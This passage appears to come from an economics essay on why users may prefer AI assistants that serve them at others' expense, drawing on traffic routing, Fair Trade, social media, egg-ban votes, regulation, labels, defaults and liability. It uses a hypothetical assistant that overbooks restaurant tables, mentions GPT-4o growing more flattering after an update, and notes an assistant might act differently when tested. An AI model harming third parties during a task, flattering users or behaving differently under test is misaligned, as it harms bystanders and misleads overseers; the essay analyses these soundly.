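*x* × 60*x* + (1 − *x*) × 60 = 60(1 − *x* + *x*²),

which is lowest when *x* is one half. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45.

Nobody loses from this split, because the drivers on the wide road spend the same 60 minutes as before. But it won't last if people choose freely, since each driver on the wide road could save almost 30 minutes by moving to the narrow one. The drivers could share the gain by taking turns, so that everyone averages 45 minutes over two days.

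Restraint here requires no sacrifice at first, but it requires more as more drivers move to the wide road. When everyone is on the narrow road, a driver who moves to the wide one still takes 60 minutes and saves the others nearly an hour in total. Once half have moved, the next driver would give up 30 minutes to save the others a total of 30. In the example of the 100 users and the considerate assistant, by contrast, each adopter gave up the same amount regardless of how many others had adopted it.

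Each driver on the narrow road delays the others there by about 60*x* minutes in total. If drivers counted that delay as their own, the narrow road would seem to take 120*x* minutes, and they would stop switching to it at *x* = ½. A toll can have this effect, and so can a program that adds the delay to a route's travel time.

The loss can be larger than this. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total, which is the ratio of 60 to 45. If delays grow without limit as a road approaches its capacity, the ratio has no upper limit.

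### What navigation apps do to traffic

A navigation app that finds each driver the quickest route is user-aligned, but its effect on everyone else depends partly on how many people follow it. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. They varied the share of drivers using an app from none to all. Drivers without an app took the fastest route, with some random error.

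In heavy traffic, carbon dioxide emissions fell when a few drivers used a navigation app, but in many cases the benefit shrank or reversed as more did. In Rome, Bing Maps cut emissions most at 20 per cent adoption, and at higher levels it raised them by as much as 9 per cent compared with no app at all. In Milan, though, Google Maps and TomTom's services cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them. The apps concentrated drivers on fewer roads, which did more damage in Rome because those roads were already busy. Even a TomTom setting designed to save fuel followed a similar pattern, which shows that a route can reduce one car's emissions without reducing the city's total.

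Self-driving cars may raise the same problem. *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) simulates people driving to work for 300 days on the street networks of Ingolstadt and Provins, then replaces some of them with self-driving cars that learn routes by trial and error. When each car learned to minimise its own travel time, the remaining human drivers could end up with longer travel times. When the cars were also trained to reduce the delay they caused others, human drivers lost less time and the self-driving cars got faster too. Training only the 40 per cent of cars with the largest effect on others in this way worked about as well as training all of them. In these simulations, the socially aligned design benefits its users as a group, although any one car might still save time by going back to the selfish route.

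Google has tried a mild version of this in ten US cities. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city when another route took a similar time. Over six months, the app alternated between normal and modified routing from day to day. The change affected fewer than 2 per cent of the observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted stretches and by about 0.35 per cent across all the roads affected.

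This is Google's account of its own experiment, and the gains are small. Google changed the routes for drivers, so the experiment didn't test what they would choose. But it does show that a supplier can get the easy part of the benefit without persuading each driver to give something up. Going further would mean sending people on noticeably slower routes, and some of them might switch apps.

### Paying more for Fair Trade coffee

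Shoppers who pay extra for ethical products give up money voluntarily. The Fair Trade label, for example, is meant to guarantee farmers better terms, including a minimum price. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) cites a survey in which more than 75 per cent of US coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee, about 16 per cent above the average price.

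Hainmueller and colleagues measured what shoppers actually bought in experiments at 26 stores of a US grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. They first put either a Fair Trade label or a generic placebo label on the two best-selling bulk coffees, at the usual prices. Sales were almost 10 per cent higher with the Fair Trade label. They then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive coffee held fairly steady after an 8 per cent increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30 per cent after a 9 per cent increase, as people switched to cheap coffees without the label.

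The store would therefore have earned about 8 per cent more revenue from the expensive coffee at the higher price, but about 24 per cent less from the cheap one. These revealed preferences don't show how many survey respondents were insincere, because different people took part and the price increases were smaller than the 16 per cent in the survey. The people who switched may still have cared a little about farmers, like the chatbot user who valued considerate behaviour but not enough to give up a more useful product.

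One shopper's choice can do some good whatever other people buy. When the market price was above the guaranteed minimum, Fair Trade farmers at the time received an extra 20 cents a pound. But someone who cares about farmers also benefits when other people pay the extra, and so has a reason to free ride. The same incentive could lead a shopper to buy the cheapest eggs but vote for better treatment of hens. Hainmueller and colleagues did not test these motives, and they cautioned that earlier studies of whether certification makes farmers better off were crude.

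Fair Trade also depends on trust, because buyers can't tell from the coffee how a company treats its farmers. Economists call a feature that buyers can check before purchase, such as price or colour, a *search attribute*. Taste is an *experience attribute*, which buyers discover through use. Farm conditions are a *credence attribute*, which buyers can't verify even after use. A careless producer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost and drive the careful one out of the market. An independent certifier that visits farms and checks contracts can turn the hidden attribute into one that shoppers can see on the packet.

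### Why students stay on TikTok

Some students use social media but would pay to have it disappear from their campus. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The choices involved real money, and a random-price method gave students a reason to answer honestly.

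| Average value of four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when the other participants are also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| What a user would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| The same, averaged over users and non-users | $43 | $9 |

On these averages, a TikTok user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had the app. Quitting while others stayed would make the user another $55 worse off, or $79 in total, so staying is the better of two bad options. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief on the same experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, reports that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who would prefer a world without the platform. Forty per cent of those TikTok users and 76 per cent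 of those Instagram users gave it as their main reason.

These students often stay to avoid being left out rather than to free ride. An agreement to quit together might also be easier to keep than one among the 100 assistant users, because an app is worth less once friends have left. But TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave when they expected only some of the others to go, so many would be tempted to stay.

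The averages don't show how much users disagreed. In the experiment, only 46 per cent of Instagram users put a negative value on having it on campus. Stated and revealed preferences also differed. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app with money at stake, but only 33 per cent said they would rather live in a world without it. College students may also fear missing out more than older people do.

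Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can win users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. X, for instance, hides full threads from people without an account. A powerful AI delegate might attract buyers in the same way if people without one kept doing worse in negotiations. In the simulation by Fernandes and colleagues, selfish AI made people without AI much poorer. Someone in that position might buy a delegate in self-defence and still wish nobody had one.

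### Privacy is only a partial match

People often say they care about privacy and then give away personal data for a free app or a small discount. This pattern, known as the *privacy paradox*, resembles the AI gap, but much of the harm falls on the person making the choice. Someone who lets a game track their location can play immediately, while the possible harm is distant and hard to trace to any one app. If they regret it later, temptation or ignorance explains the choice better than free riding. People may also overstate their concern when the choice is only hypothetical (hypothetical bias).

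Other people bear the rest of the harm. Someone who uploads an address book gives away friends' phone numbers, and a DNA test reveals something about the customer's siblings. A company can also use data from some people to make guesses about others like them, so being careful protects a person less as more people share. Even someone who values privacy highly may then stop bothering. Chatbots combine these problems, because a user who asks for advice about a quarrel may reveal a partner's secrets along with their own.

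### The cases compared

The last column lists changes that coincided with an improvement or, in a trial, produced one.

| Case | Who is harmed | Can buyers see the difference? | Does one person's restraint help? | What reduced the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy vehicles | Mostly people in other vehicles | Weight yes, danger to others less so | Yes, by lowering the risk in each crash | More compatible designs and closer weights |
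| Route choice | Other drivers | Their own travel time, but not the delay they cause | Yes, by a tiny amount for each driver | Google's rerouting, slightly |
| Fair Trade coffee | Poorly paid farmers | Only with a label they trust | Yes, if the extra money reaches farmers | Certification, among shoppers willing to pay |
| Social media | Non-users and many users | Yes, but friends' presence matters more | Very little, and leaving alone is costly | No remedy that Bursztyn and colleagues measured |
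| Personal data | Mostly the person sharing it, partly others | Rarely | Yes for oneself, less for others | No general remedy |
| An AI assistant that overbooks restaurants | Restaurants and other diners | Rarely | Yes, by freeing a few tables | No measured remedy yet |

The overbooking assistant is closest to a heavy car in whom it harms and to unlabelled coffee in how little its buyer can see. AI delegates that people buy only because everyone else has one are closer to social media.

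### What is different about AI

An AI assistant can change overnight, as GPT-4o did when an update made it more flattering, whereas a pickup weighs the same five years after its owner bought it. Someone who pays extra for a considerate assistant is relying on its developer to keep it that way. But updates can also make repairs much faster, because a developer can correct every copy of a hosted assistant at once, while safer vehicle designs help only as people replace their old cars.

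Alignment is also harder to inspect than a farm. Suppose an assistant treats a third party unfairly in one booking out of 1,000. An inspector who checks 100 bookings at random has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and would need to check about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case. Running 3,000 simulated bookings may be cheap, but the result is useful only if the tests resemble ordinary use and the assistant behaves the same way when tested. The next update could also make the certificate outdated.

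The third difference is that a few suppliers set the defaults for very many people. Millions of buyers choose how heavy their cars will be, but Google could change the routes it suggests in ten cities with one software update. A large supplier may even have a selfish reason for restraint, because its own users get in each other's way.

Pigou's roads show how strong that reason is. Suppose one app directs a share *s* of the drivers to minimise its own users' average time, and everyone else takes the narrow road. The app does best by sending half its users to the wide road. Its users then average 60 − 15*s* minutes, while everyone else takes 60 − 30*s*. An app with 40 per cent of drivers would cut its users' average to 54 minutes and other drivers' time to 48. With all the drivers, it would reach the lowest possible average, 45 minutes.

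A bigger supplier therefore has more reason to be considerate, but drivers who don't use its app save twice as much time as those who do. Some users would notice and switch to a rival that always sends them down the narrow road. The same reasoning only partly applies to restaurant tables. If most diners used Assistant A, its users would keep finding restaurants full, so its developer would have a reason to stop the extra bookings. The restaurants' losses would not give the developer a reason to stop unless the restaurants could make it pay or refuse its bookings.

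## Would rules that bind everyone close the gap, and would people accept them?

A developer that loses nothing when its assistants leave restaurant tables empty has little reason to change them, but a law could give users a reason to switch. In the example of the 100 users, each loses 3.90 by switching alone to a considerate assistant. A penalty of 4 for keeping the self-serving one makes switching better by 0.10, whatever the others do. All 100 then switch, each ends up with 6 instead of nothing, and nobody pays the penalty.

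Any penalty above 3.90 has this effect if inspectors catch every offender. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be above 39. Enforcement also costs money, and if it costs each user more than 6, the users are better off without the rule.

A user can, without contradiction, vote for the penalty and keep the self-serving assistant until the penalty takes effect. She would lose 3.90 by switching alone, which changes only one assistant, but gain 6 if her vote decided the result, which would change all 100. However, one vote rarely decides the result, so she might also vote yes just to express approval.

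### Voting for cage-free eggs

In 2018 Californians voted to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) matched the votes from 18,837 precincts with sales records from shops. Sixty-two per cent of voters supported the ban, but only 15 per cent of the eggs sold that year were cage-free. Cage-free eggs cost $1.37 more a dozen on average. Both figures measure what people did, although voters give up very little by voting.

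Vukina and colleagues explain the gap the same way as the example of the 100 users. Suppose a shopper would pay 5 cents for each dozen caged eggs that disappears from the market, no matter who would have bought it. She won't pay $1.37 extra to replace her own dozen. But if she is one of 100 people who each buy a dozen, a ban replaces all 100 dozen. That is worth $5 to her and costs her only $1.37, so she votes for the ban but keeps buying caged eggs until it takes effect.

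With 100 buyers, the same is true of anyone who values the change at between 1.37 cents and $1.37 a dozen. With millions of buyers, the lower limit is close to zero. So we can tell from a vote for the ban that someone cares about hens at least a little, but we learn almost nothing about how much they would pay.

The gap was larger in precincts where cage-free eggs cost more relative to ordinary ones, as the model predicts. It was smaller where more voters belonged to right-leaning parties, which Vukina and colleagues use as a stand-in for people who don't care about animal welfare. But these voters may just dislike regulation. The model also predicts a larger gap when a rule binds more people, which can't be tested with a single statewide vote.

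In a laboratory experiment, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, tested whether people who choose caged eggs would also vote to ban them. Using real food and real money, they offered participants a cheaper cookie made with caged eggs, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, or nothing. Participants then voted in groups on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie, and chose again if the ban passed. In the control condition, about 80 per cent of those who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban it. The gap in California therefore can't be due entirely to vegans who vote against eggs they never buy.

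Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that the experimenters also tested whether people had misunderstood what they were buying, and found some support for this. But even when participants had clear information about the eggs, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free cookie's market share.

The gap between votes and purchases should be larger in big groups if people vote for a ban because it affects more hens than one purchase does, or if they vote to express an opinion because their vote is unlikely to matter. But the gap was larger in groups of about five than in groups of about 50. The remaining possibility for Lusk is that people are more public-minded as voters than as shoppers, though he admits this explanation is not very satisfying.

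This result counts against free riding as the main cause, but not decisively, because a ban on 50 people's cookies does little more for hens than a ban on five people's, whereas California's ban affected billions of eggs. The experiment does show that the same person can buy a product and vote to ban it within minutes. The ban also had a drawback, since between 22 and 43 per cent of people who had bought a cookie bought none afterwards.

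### Voting against a rule that would help

People may also reject a rule that would leave them better off. *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2016) found that a majority of participants in a laboratory experiment voted against a policy that would have helped them overcome a social dilemma. These voters noticed the policy's direct cost but underestimated how much it would change other people's behaviour.

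One of the 100 users could make this mistake by assuming the penalty will change only her own choice. She would then expect to lose 3.90 and vote no. She would expect to gain only if she believed at least 40 of the other 99 would switch too. The same mistake might help explain why respondents in the 2015 car surveys mostly opposed a rule they considered moral, although the surveys didn't cover what they expected other people to do.

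Support for a rule can depend heavily on its form. *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy* (Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti, 2026) gave participants a vote between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would make them better off. Only 27.5 per cent supported a tax on the harmful choice. Support rose to 41.7 per cent when the tax was combined with "priority" incentives, designed to make the reform attractive even to voters who misjudge how others will respond. A reform that used only these incentives won 70 per cent.

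A ban may also be easier to understand than a tax, because voters can see that it removes an option for everyone. That could be one reason Californians supported the egg ban while participants in these experiments rejected taxes that would have helped them. The polls on AI rules didn't ask people whether they would accept a penalty on their own assistants.

### How many people cooperate if others do?

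A rule doesn't have to change everybody's mind if many people already want to cooperate. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. For every token someone gave to a shared project, each member of the group, including the giver, received 0.4 tokens. The giver lost 0.6 of a token, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

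Students stated how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three. Any of these answers could determine what they were paid, so they are revealed preferences. The students fell into these groups:

| Type | Share | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 50% | Gave more when others gave more |
| Free riders | 30% | Always gave nothing |
| Hump-shaped contributors | 14% | Roughly matched others up to 10 tokens, then gave less |
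| Others | 7% | Followed some other pattern |

The sample was small, but *Conditional cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications, totaling more than 7,000 observations, and found that the results broadly held. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, and free riding was frequent. Some of this cooperation may come from confusion, though. When other researchers had people play the game against computers, so that their gifts benefited nobody else, about half still looked like conditional cooperators.

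Conditional cooperation can collapse without a rule. Suppose that in each round, half of a large group match the previous round's average contribution and the rest give nothing. If the matchers first give 10 tokens each, the average is 5. They then give 5, the average falls to 2.5, and it keeps halving. Most of the conditional cooperators in Zurich also gave somewhat less than the others' average, which would make the decline faster. A penalty could prevent this by making the free riders contribute and giving everyone else a reason to expect that they will.

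### One setting for every car

Gogoll and Müller (2017) use the logic of the social dilemma to defend a mandatory ethics setting for self-driving cars, which they compare with a personal setting that each driver chooses. They argue that a car that might sacrifice its owner would be in people's own interest if everybody had to have one, although most people assume that nobody would want such a car.

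Suppose every dilemma involves one passenger and ten pedestrians, and a person is equally likely to be any of the 11. The person's chance of dying in a dilemma is 10 in 11 if all cars protect their passengers, and 1 in 11 if all cars minimise deaths.

The mandatory setting doesn't benefit everyone, however, because some people ride a lot and hardly walk. In this example, a person loses from the rule if their ratio of riding to walking is more than ten times the average. If each dilemma involved only two pedestrians, the limit would fall to twice the average, and many commuters might exceed it. Someone above the limit could understand the argument and still vote against the rule.

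Another objection is that a mandatory setting lets the state decide whom a person's car may sacrifice, even if the owner thinks the decision is wrong. *No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both mandatory and personal settings because each programs a car to choose one human life over another. It argues for cars with no ethics setting. But engineers would still have to decide how much room such a car gives a cyclist, so part of the decision would be left to them. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (2022) defends a hybrid of mandatory and personal settings, drawing on research into how the presentation of options affects what people choose.

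People might also refuse to buy the cars, as the purchase ratings in the 2015 surveys suggested. The argument for a mandatory setting compares two situations in which everyone rides in a self-driving car, so it doesn't cover people who keep their old cars.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving forbids cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics, but it does not settle how they should divide risk between passengers and pedestrians. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) describes the law's treatment of moral dilemmas as "(non-)regulation".

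### Users who check and developers who cut corners

A penalty works only if someone notices the offence. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal repeatedly with an AI developer and can pay to check whether its system is safe. In the main example, a user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 per round from an unsafe one. The developer earns 4 per round from a user who adopts, but must either spend 0.5 per round making the system safe or pay a penalty.

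A user who checks every time will abandon an unsafe system after one round. Over ten rounds, the developer's average earnings per round are:

| | Safe system | Unsafe system, penalty of 0.1 | Unsafe system, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User never checks | 3.50 | 3.90 | 3.00 |
| User always checks | 3.50 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

If nobody checks, developers choose safety only when the penalty exceeds the 0.5 that safety costs. Checking can make up for a weak penalty because an unsafe developer loses customers. With these numbers and a penalty of 0.1, safety is the more profitable choice as long as about 12 per cent of users always check and the rest always adopt.

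But when every system is safe, a user who stops checking saves money and loses nothing. Each user would therefore rather leave the checking to others, which creates a second social dilemma. If too many users stop checking, developers can once again profit from cutting safety.

Bashir and colleagues simulated this with a penalty of 0.1. Developers made their systems safe when checking reduced users' payoffs only slightly. When checking reduced payoffs by 0.5, developers alternated between safe and unsafe systems. When it reduced them by 1, users eventually stopped adopting AI and developers stopped making it safe. In another simulation, users learned from their own experience and kept trying different strategies. Safe systems then persisted at larger reductions because some users continued to check.

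The mathematical analysis finds three simple outcomes that can last:

- **Everyone adopts safe AI** if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.
- **Everyone adopts unsafe AI** if the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety and users still gain from the unsafe system.
- **Nobody adopts AI, and developers make it unsafe,** if an unsafe system harms its users.

The last outcome can persist even with a very large penalty. A developer with no customers earns nothing from making its system safe, and in the model it pays no penalty for a system nobody uses. So strong penalties can preserve a safe market but may not bring back users who have already left.

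In this model, unsafe AI affects only its users. If an assistant harms strangers instead, its user gets the full benefit either way and has no selfish reason to check it. Users' checks then can't replace a penalty, so the penalty has to be larger than the cost of safety. Someone else, such as a regulator or the restaurants, also has to notice the harm. The model assumes the penalty always follows, which makes enforcement look easier than it is.

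### When a safety rule makes a race worse

Requiring more caution doesn't always help, even when companies are racing. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model developers who can work safely or skip precautions and work *s* times as fast. An unsafe developer loses everything it has earned with probability *p*. When the race is short and the final prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, the average return from unsafe work, compared with safe work, is *s*(1 − *p*) if everyone makes the same choice. Developers as a group therefore do better with safe work when

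*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Competition favours safe behaviour only when the risk is higher still:

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, the limits are 33 and 78 per cent. A safety rule has different effects on either side of them:

| Risk of disaster | What developers choose | Effect of a safety rule on their average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Reduces it |
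| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Increases it |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Has little effect |

The range in which a rule helps grows with the number of competitors. But in a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the final prize, developers can become too cautious. Han, Pereira and colleagues find that when the risk of disaster is low in such a race, encouraging faster, less careful work can increase the average payoff.

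These payoffs belong to the developers. In an extension of the model, they share the damage from a disaster, but the calculation still leaves out people who take no part in the race. With a 20 per cent risk, skipping precautions increases the developers' average return by a fifth. A safety rule would reduce that return, but could still benefit society if outsiders' expected losses from skipping precautions were greater than the developers' gains. The model therefore isn't evidence that the public should accept a 20 per cent risk, but it shows why regulators need to estimate both the danger and the benefit of speed before they impose a rule.

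### What the law covers in October 2026

The European Union has the broadest binding rules for the developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The EU's AI Act has required these developers to document their models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, or limit or end the model's availability on the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

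Under the condition in *Trust or Check?*, a fine of 3 per cent deters a company only if cutting safety would save it less than the fine. The deterrent is weaker if the company might not be caught. But losing access to the EU market could cost the company much more than the fine.

Assistant A would probably satisfy these rules. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers to things such as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and a serious incident means something like a death or major damage to property. Three abandoned restaurant bookings are not a systemic risk or a serious incident. A developer could document its model, test it for dangerous abilities and secure it against theft, and still sell an assistant that leaves restaurant tables empty every night.

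Illinois will also require audits from 2028. An audit checks a company against a standard, so whether it protects third parties depends on what the standard requires. An auditor who checks only whether a company manages catastrophic risks would have no reason to look for other harms to third parties, such as empty tables.

The law can protect third parties when it names a specific harm. The AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk and, from December 2027, will require its developers to examine their data for bias. This will protect job applicants, who don't choose the employer's software. Lawmakers could also require booking assistants to cancel tables their users don't want. But they would need a separate rule for each kind of harm, and Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the necessary rules in advance.

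The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than either law. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each of the six companies that signed, according to the Associated Press. The auditors can make a rival's behaviour easier to see, which might help companies that are willing to be careful if others are too. But the accord applies only to those six companies.

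### Evasion and lost benefits

Some people will try to avoid any rule that makes their assistant less useful to them. They could use a foreign service or download an *open-weight* model, which anyone can copy and run. They could also alter a considerate model to put them first. The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell models in the EU, but it does little to stop someone from modifying a model at home.

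A rule can leave people who comply better off even if many others evade it. If 30 of the 100 users evade it, the other 70 each gain 3 compared with having no rule, while the evaders each gain 7. Those who comply still gain as long as no more than 59 people evade. But conditional cooperators may see the evaders doing better and stop complying, so evasion could grow.

Rules about conduct are harder to avoid than rules about models. If the law limits each diner to one booking an evening, a restaurant or booking site can enforce the limit without knowing which AI system made the reservation. A diner with a modified assistant would also need a false name to get around it. Such rules work less well when an assistant's victims can't identify its user, or don't know that anyone has harmed them.

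A rule can also deprive people of a useful product. Suppose any booking assistant saves its user 20 a year, and the numbers in the earlier example are also annual. A considerate assistant leaves its user with 16, and everyone gains another 10 if nobody uses a self-serving one. With the rule, each person gets 26 a year instead of 20, a gain of 60 over ten years.

If the rule delays all assistants, every user loses 16 for each year of waiting, so any delay longer than three years and nine months would cancel the ten-year gain. People who give up their assistants because of the rule also lose 16 a year each, and if 38 or more of the 100 do so, the group is worse off than with no rule. The lost purchases in the cookie experiment suggest some people would quit. They would probably be those who valued their assistants least, so the actual loss might be smaller.

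## What could make the socially aligned system the better private choice?

If the considerate assistant suits users better, they have no reason to evade a rule and don't have to give up an assistant they prefer. Among the 100 users, a user who switches alone loses 3.90, so a change would have to be worth more than that to each user. The change could be better information, a different default setting, a charge for harm to others, bad publicity or an agreement with other users. Each works only on people who chose the self-serving assistant for the reason it removes.

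### Paying for a privacy label

Labels can help people who choose a self-serving system out of ignorance. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tested how much people would pay for a label on an AI shopping service. They recruited 610 people online and paid them in coins worth two cents each. Each participant chose between a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins and an AI-personalised basket worth 35. To get the personalised basket, participants had to share personal data that might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm. A leak raised the price of a later purchase by 30 coins.

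Some participants knew the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, while others knew only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. A comparison group also shared their data and faced the same possible price increase, but from a random surcharge instead of a leak.

When participants knew the exact chance, about half of each group used the AI. When they knew only the range, 56 per cent of the comparison group used it, compared with 42 per cent when the data at risk were participants' preferences, such as their taste for risk, and 34 per cent when the data were their age, gender and income. Uncertainty about the danger therefore seems to put people off sharing data, and a label could remove that uncertainty.

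Participants then bid between 0 and 30 coins for a label that guaranteed no leak in a second round, under the random-price method that rewards honest bids. The best bid was 15 coins for people who had turned the AI down, because that was the difference in value between the baskets. It was lower for people who had used the AI, because they had already accepted the risk for those 15 coins. One of these users who faced a 30 per cent chance of losing 30 coins, and didn't otherwise mind a leak, should have bid 9.

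People who had turned the AI down bid 13.6 coins on average, close to the best bid. Those who had used it bid 17.7, or about 35 cents for something worth less than 30 cents to them. These averages include the comparison group, which was bidding to avoid the surcharge, so they don't only measure what people would pay for privacy.

The best bid, 15, was also the middle of the permitted range, so random bids would have averaged 15 too. Bids close to 15 are therefore weak evidence that participants worked out the optimum. But participants did raise their bids by about 3 coins after learning that their data had leaked, while those who had drawn the surcharge hardly changed theirs.

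The bids are revealed preferences, though over small sums. The label protected the buyer's own money, and a leak harmed no other participant, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would pay for a label to protect strangers. An experimenter could test this by making the leak cost *another* participant 30 coins, so that a selfish person's best bid would be zero.

A free rider who reads an accurate label will still choose the self-serving assistant. A label on Assistant A might even attract buyers who didn't know that an assistant could hold four tables at once.

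### Who checks the label?

Real labels are less reliable than the one in the experiment, which was always right. Erlei and colleagues cite research that found discrepancies between Apple's privacy labels and the apps' actual policies. Outside audits can help, such as those for AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance. According to Schellman (2026), the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, AIUC runs agents through thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents and repeats the tests every quarter, while the auditor collects evidence and writes a report. Quarterly tests reduce the risk that an update makes a certificate outdated.

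*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out several weaknesses in the certification. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible. The vendor chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis because the companies they rated paid them, and this contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents.

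This reply covers only harms that lead to insurance claims. Few restaurants would file a claim over an empty table, so AIUC would lose little by certifying Assistant A. Compulsory audits would stop vendors from avoiding the test but would not make it cover more harms.

### Leaving the considerate setting on

Many people keep a product's default settings, perhaps because they have no strong preference or never get round to changing them. For these people, the default can matter more than what they say they want.

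The best evidence on defaults comes from electricity. Ebeling and Lotz (2015), in *Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*, ran a trial on a German supplier's website with about 42,000 households. Some had to opt in to slightly more expensive renewable electricity, while others had to opt out of it. About 7 per cent of the first group bought it, compared with 69 per cent of the second. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021) also found large effects that lasted for years when Swiss suppliers made renewable electricity the default for households and businesses.

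These buyers pay real bills, but their contracts are weaker evidence of preferences than most purchases are. Roughly six in ten German buyers would apparently have taken whichever tariff the supplier had preselected, so their choice does not show how much they value clean energy.

If the 100 users responded to defaults in the same way, 69 would keep the considerate assistant if it were the default. They would gain 2.90 each, and the 31 who switched would gain 6.90 each. If the self-serving assistant were the default, only seven would switch. Those seven would lose 3.30 each, and everyone else would gain 0.70 each.

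But each of the 69 could gain 3.90 by changing the setting, and more people would probably notice that than a small addition to an electricity bill. AI could also weaken defaults by making it easier to opt out. For example, someone could opt out just by telling their assistant to "change whatever gets me better tables."

The company that develops a model fixes some limits on what an assistant does, the company that builds a product on the model sets others, and the user can often change the rest. Ao and Wu note that both OpenAI and Anthropic combine rules that nobody can override with behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets developers choose how strictly its Gemini models filter harassment and hate speech, but always blocks certain core harms. xAI puts more emphasis on user control. The number of tables an assistant books would probably be adjustable, so the company selling the booking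 assistant would choose the default.

This booking company has less reason to choose the considerate default than an electricity supplier has to choose green power. The supplier can charge customers for renewable electricity, but the booking company would earn nothing extra for giving its customers worse tables. It might still choose that default if restaurants could refuse its bookings, if its own users often got in each other's way, or if it had to pay for the empty tables. Otherwise, it would depend on customers not noticing the worse tables, and a rival could advertise better ones.

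### Making someone pay for the harm

Liability law can take away the advantage of free riding by making people pay for the harm they cause. A user who keeps the self-serving assistant deprives the other 99 people of 9.90 in total. If the user had to pay them that amount, switching would leave the user 6 better off instead of 3.90 worse off. If the developer were liable instead and added the expected claims to the price, the self-serving assistant would cost 9.90 more and the buyer would face the same choice.

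Switching is the better choice as long as victims recover more than about 39 per cent of their losses (3.90 ÷ 9.90).

Recovering even that much could be difficult. Each of the 99 loses only 0.10 per self-serving assistant, and nobody would go to court over so little. A restaurant loses more, but it would have to show that an assistant made the booking without expecting to keep it, and that another customer would have taken the table. The developer could blame the user's instructions, and the user could say they never knew about the other three bookings.

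Proof is easier when one victim suffers a large loss. aicentral's *The coverage gap* reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. The company claims that Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts after reading the summaries.

A charge agreed in advance avoids much of the difficulty. If restaurants take card details and charge $20 for each missed booking, Assistant A's user pays $60 for the three abandoned tables, and nobody has to prove anything about AI. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from December 2026, also make proof easier. They treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect in some cases too technical for the victim to prove. But they cover harms such as injury, damage to private property and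 loss of data, so they wouldn't compensate a restaurant for lost income.

Victims who win in court may still not get paid. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million to remove a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 billion in harm. A developer that could pay the full amount would take the precaution, because it avoids an expected loss of $10 million. A start-up worth $100 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million and it would skip the precaution.

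### What insurers offer

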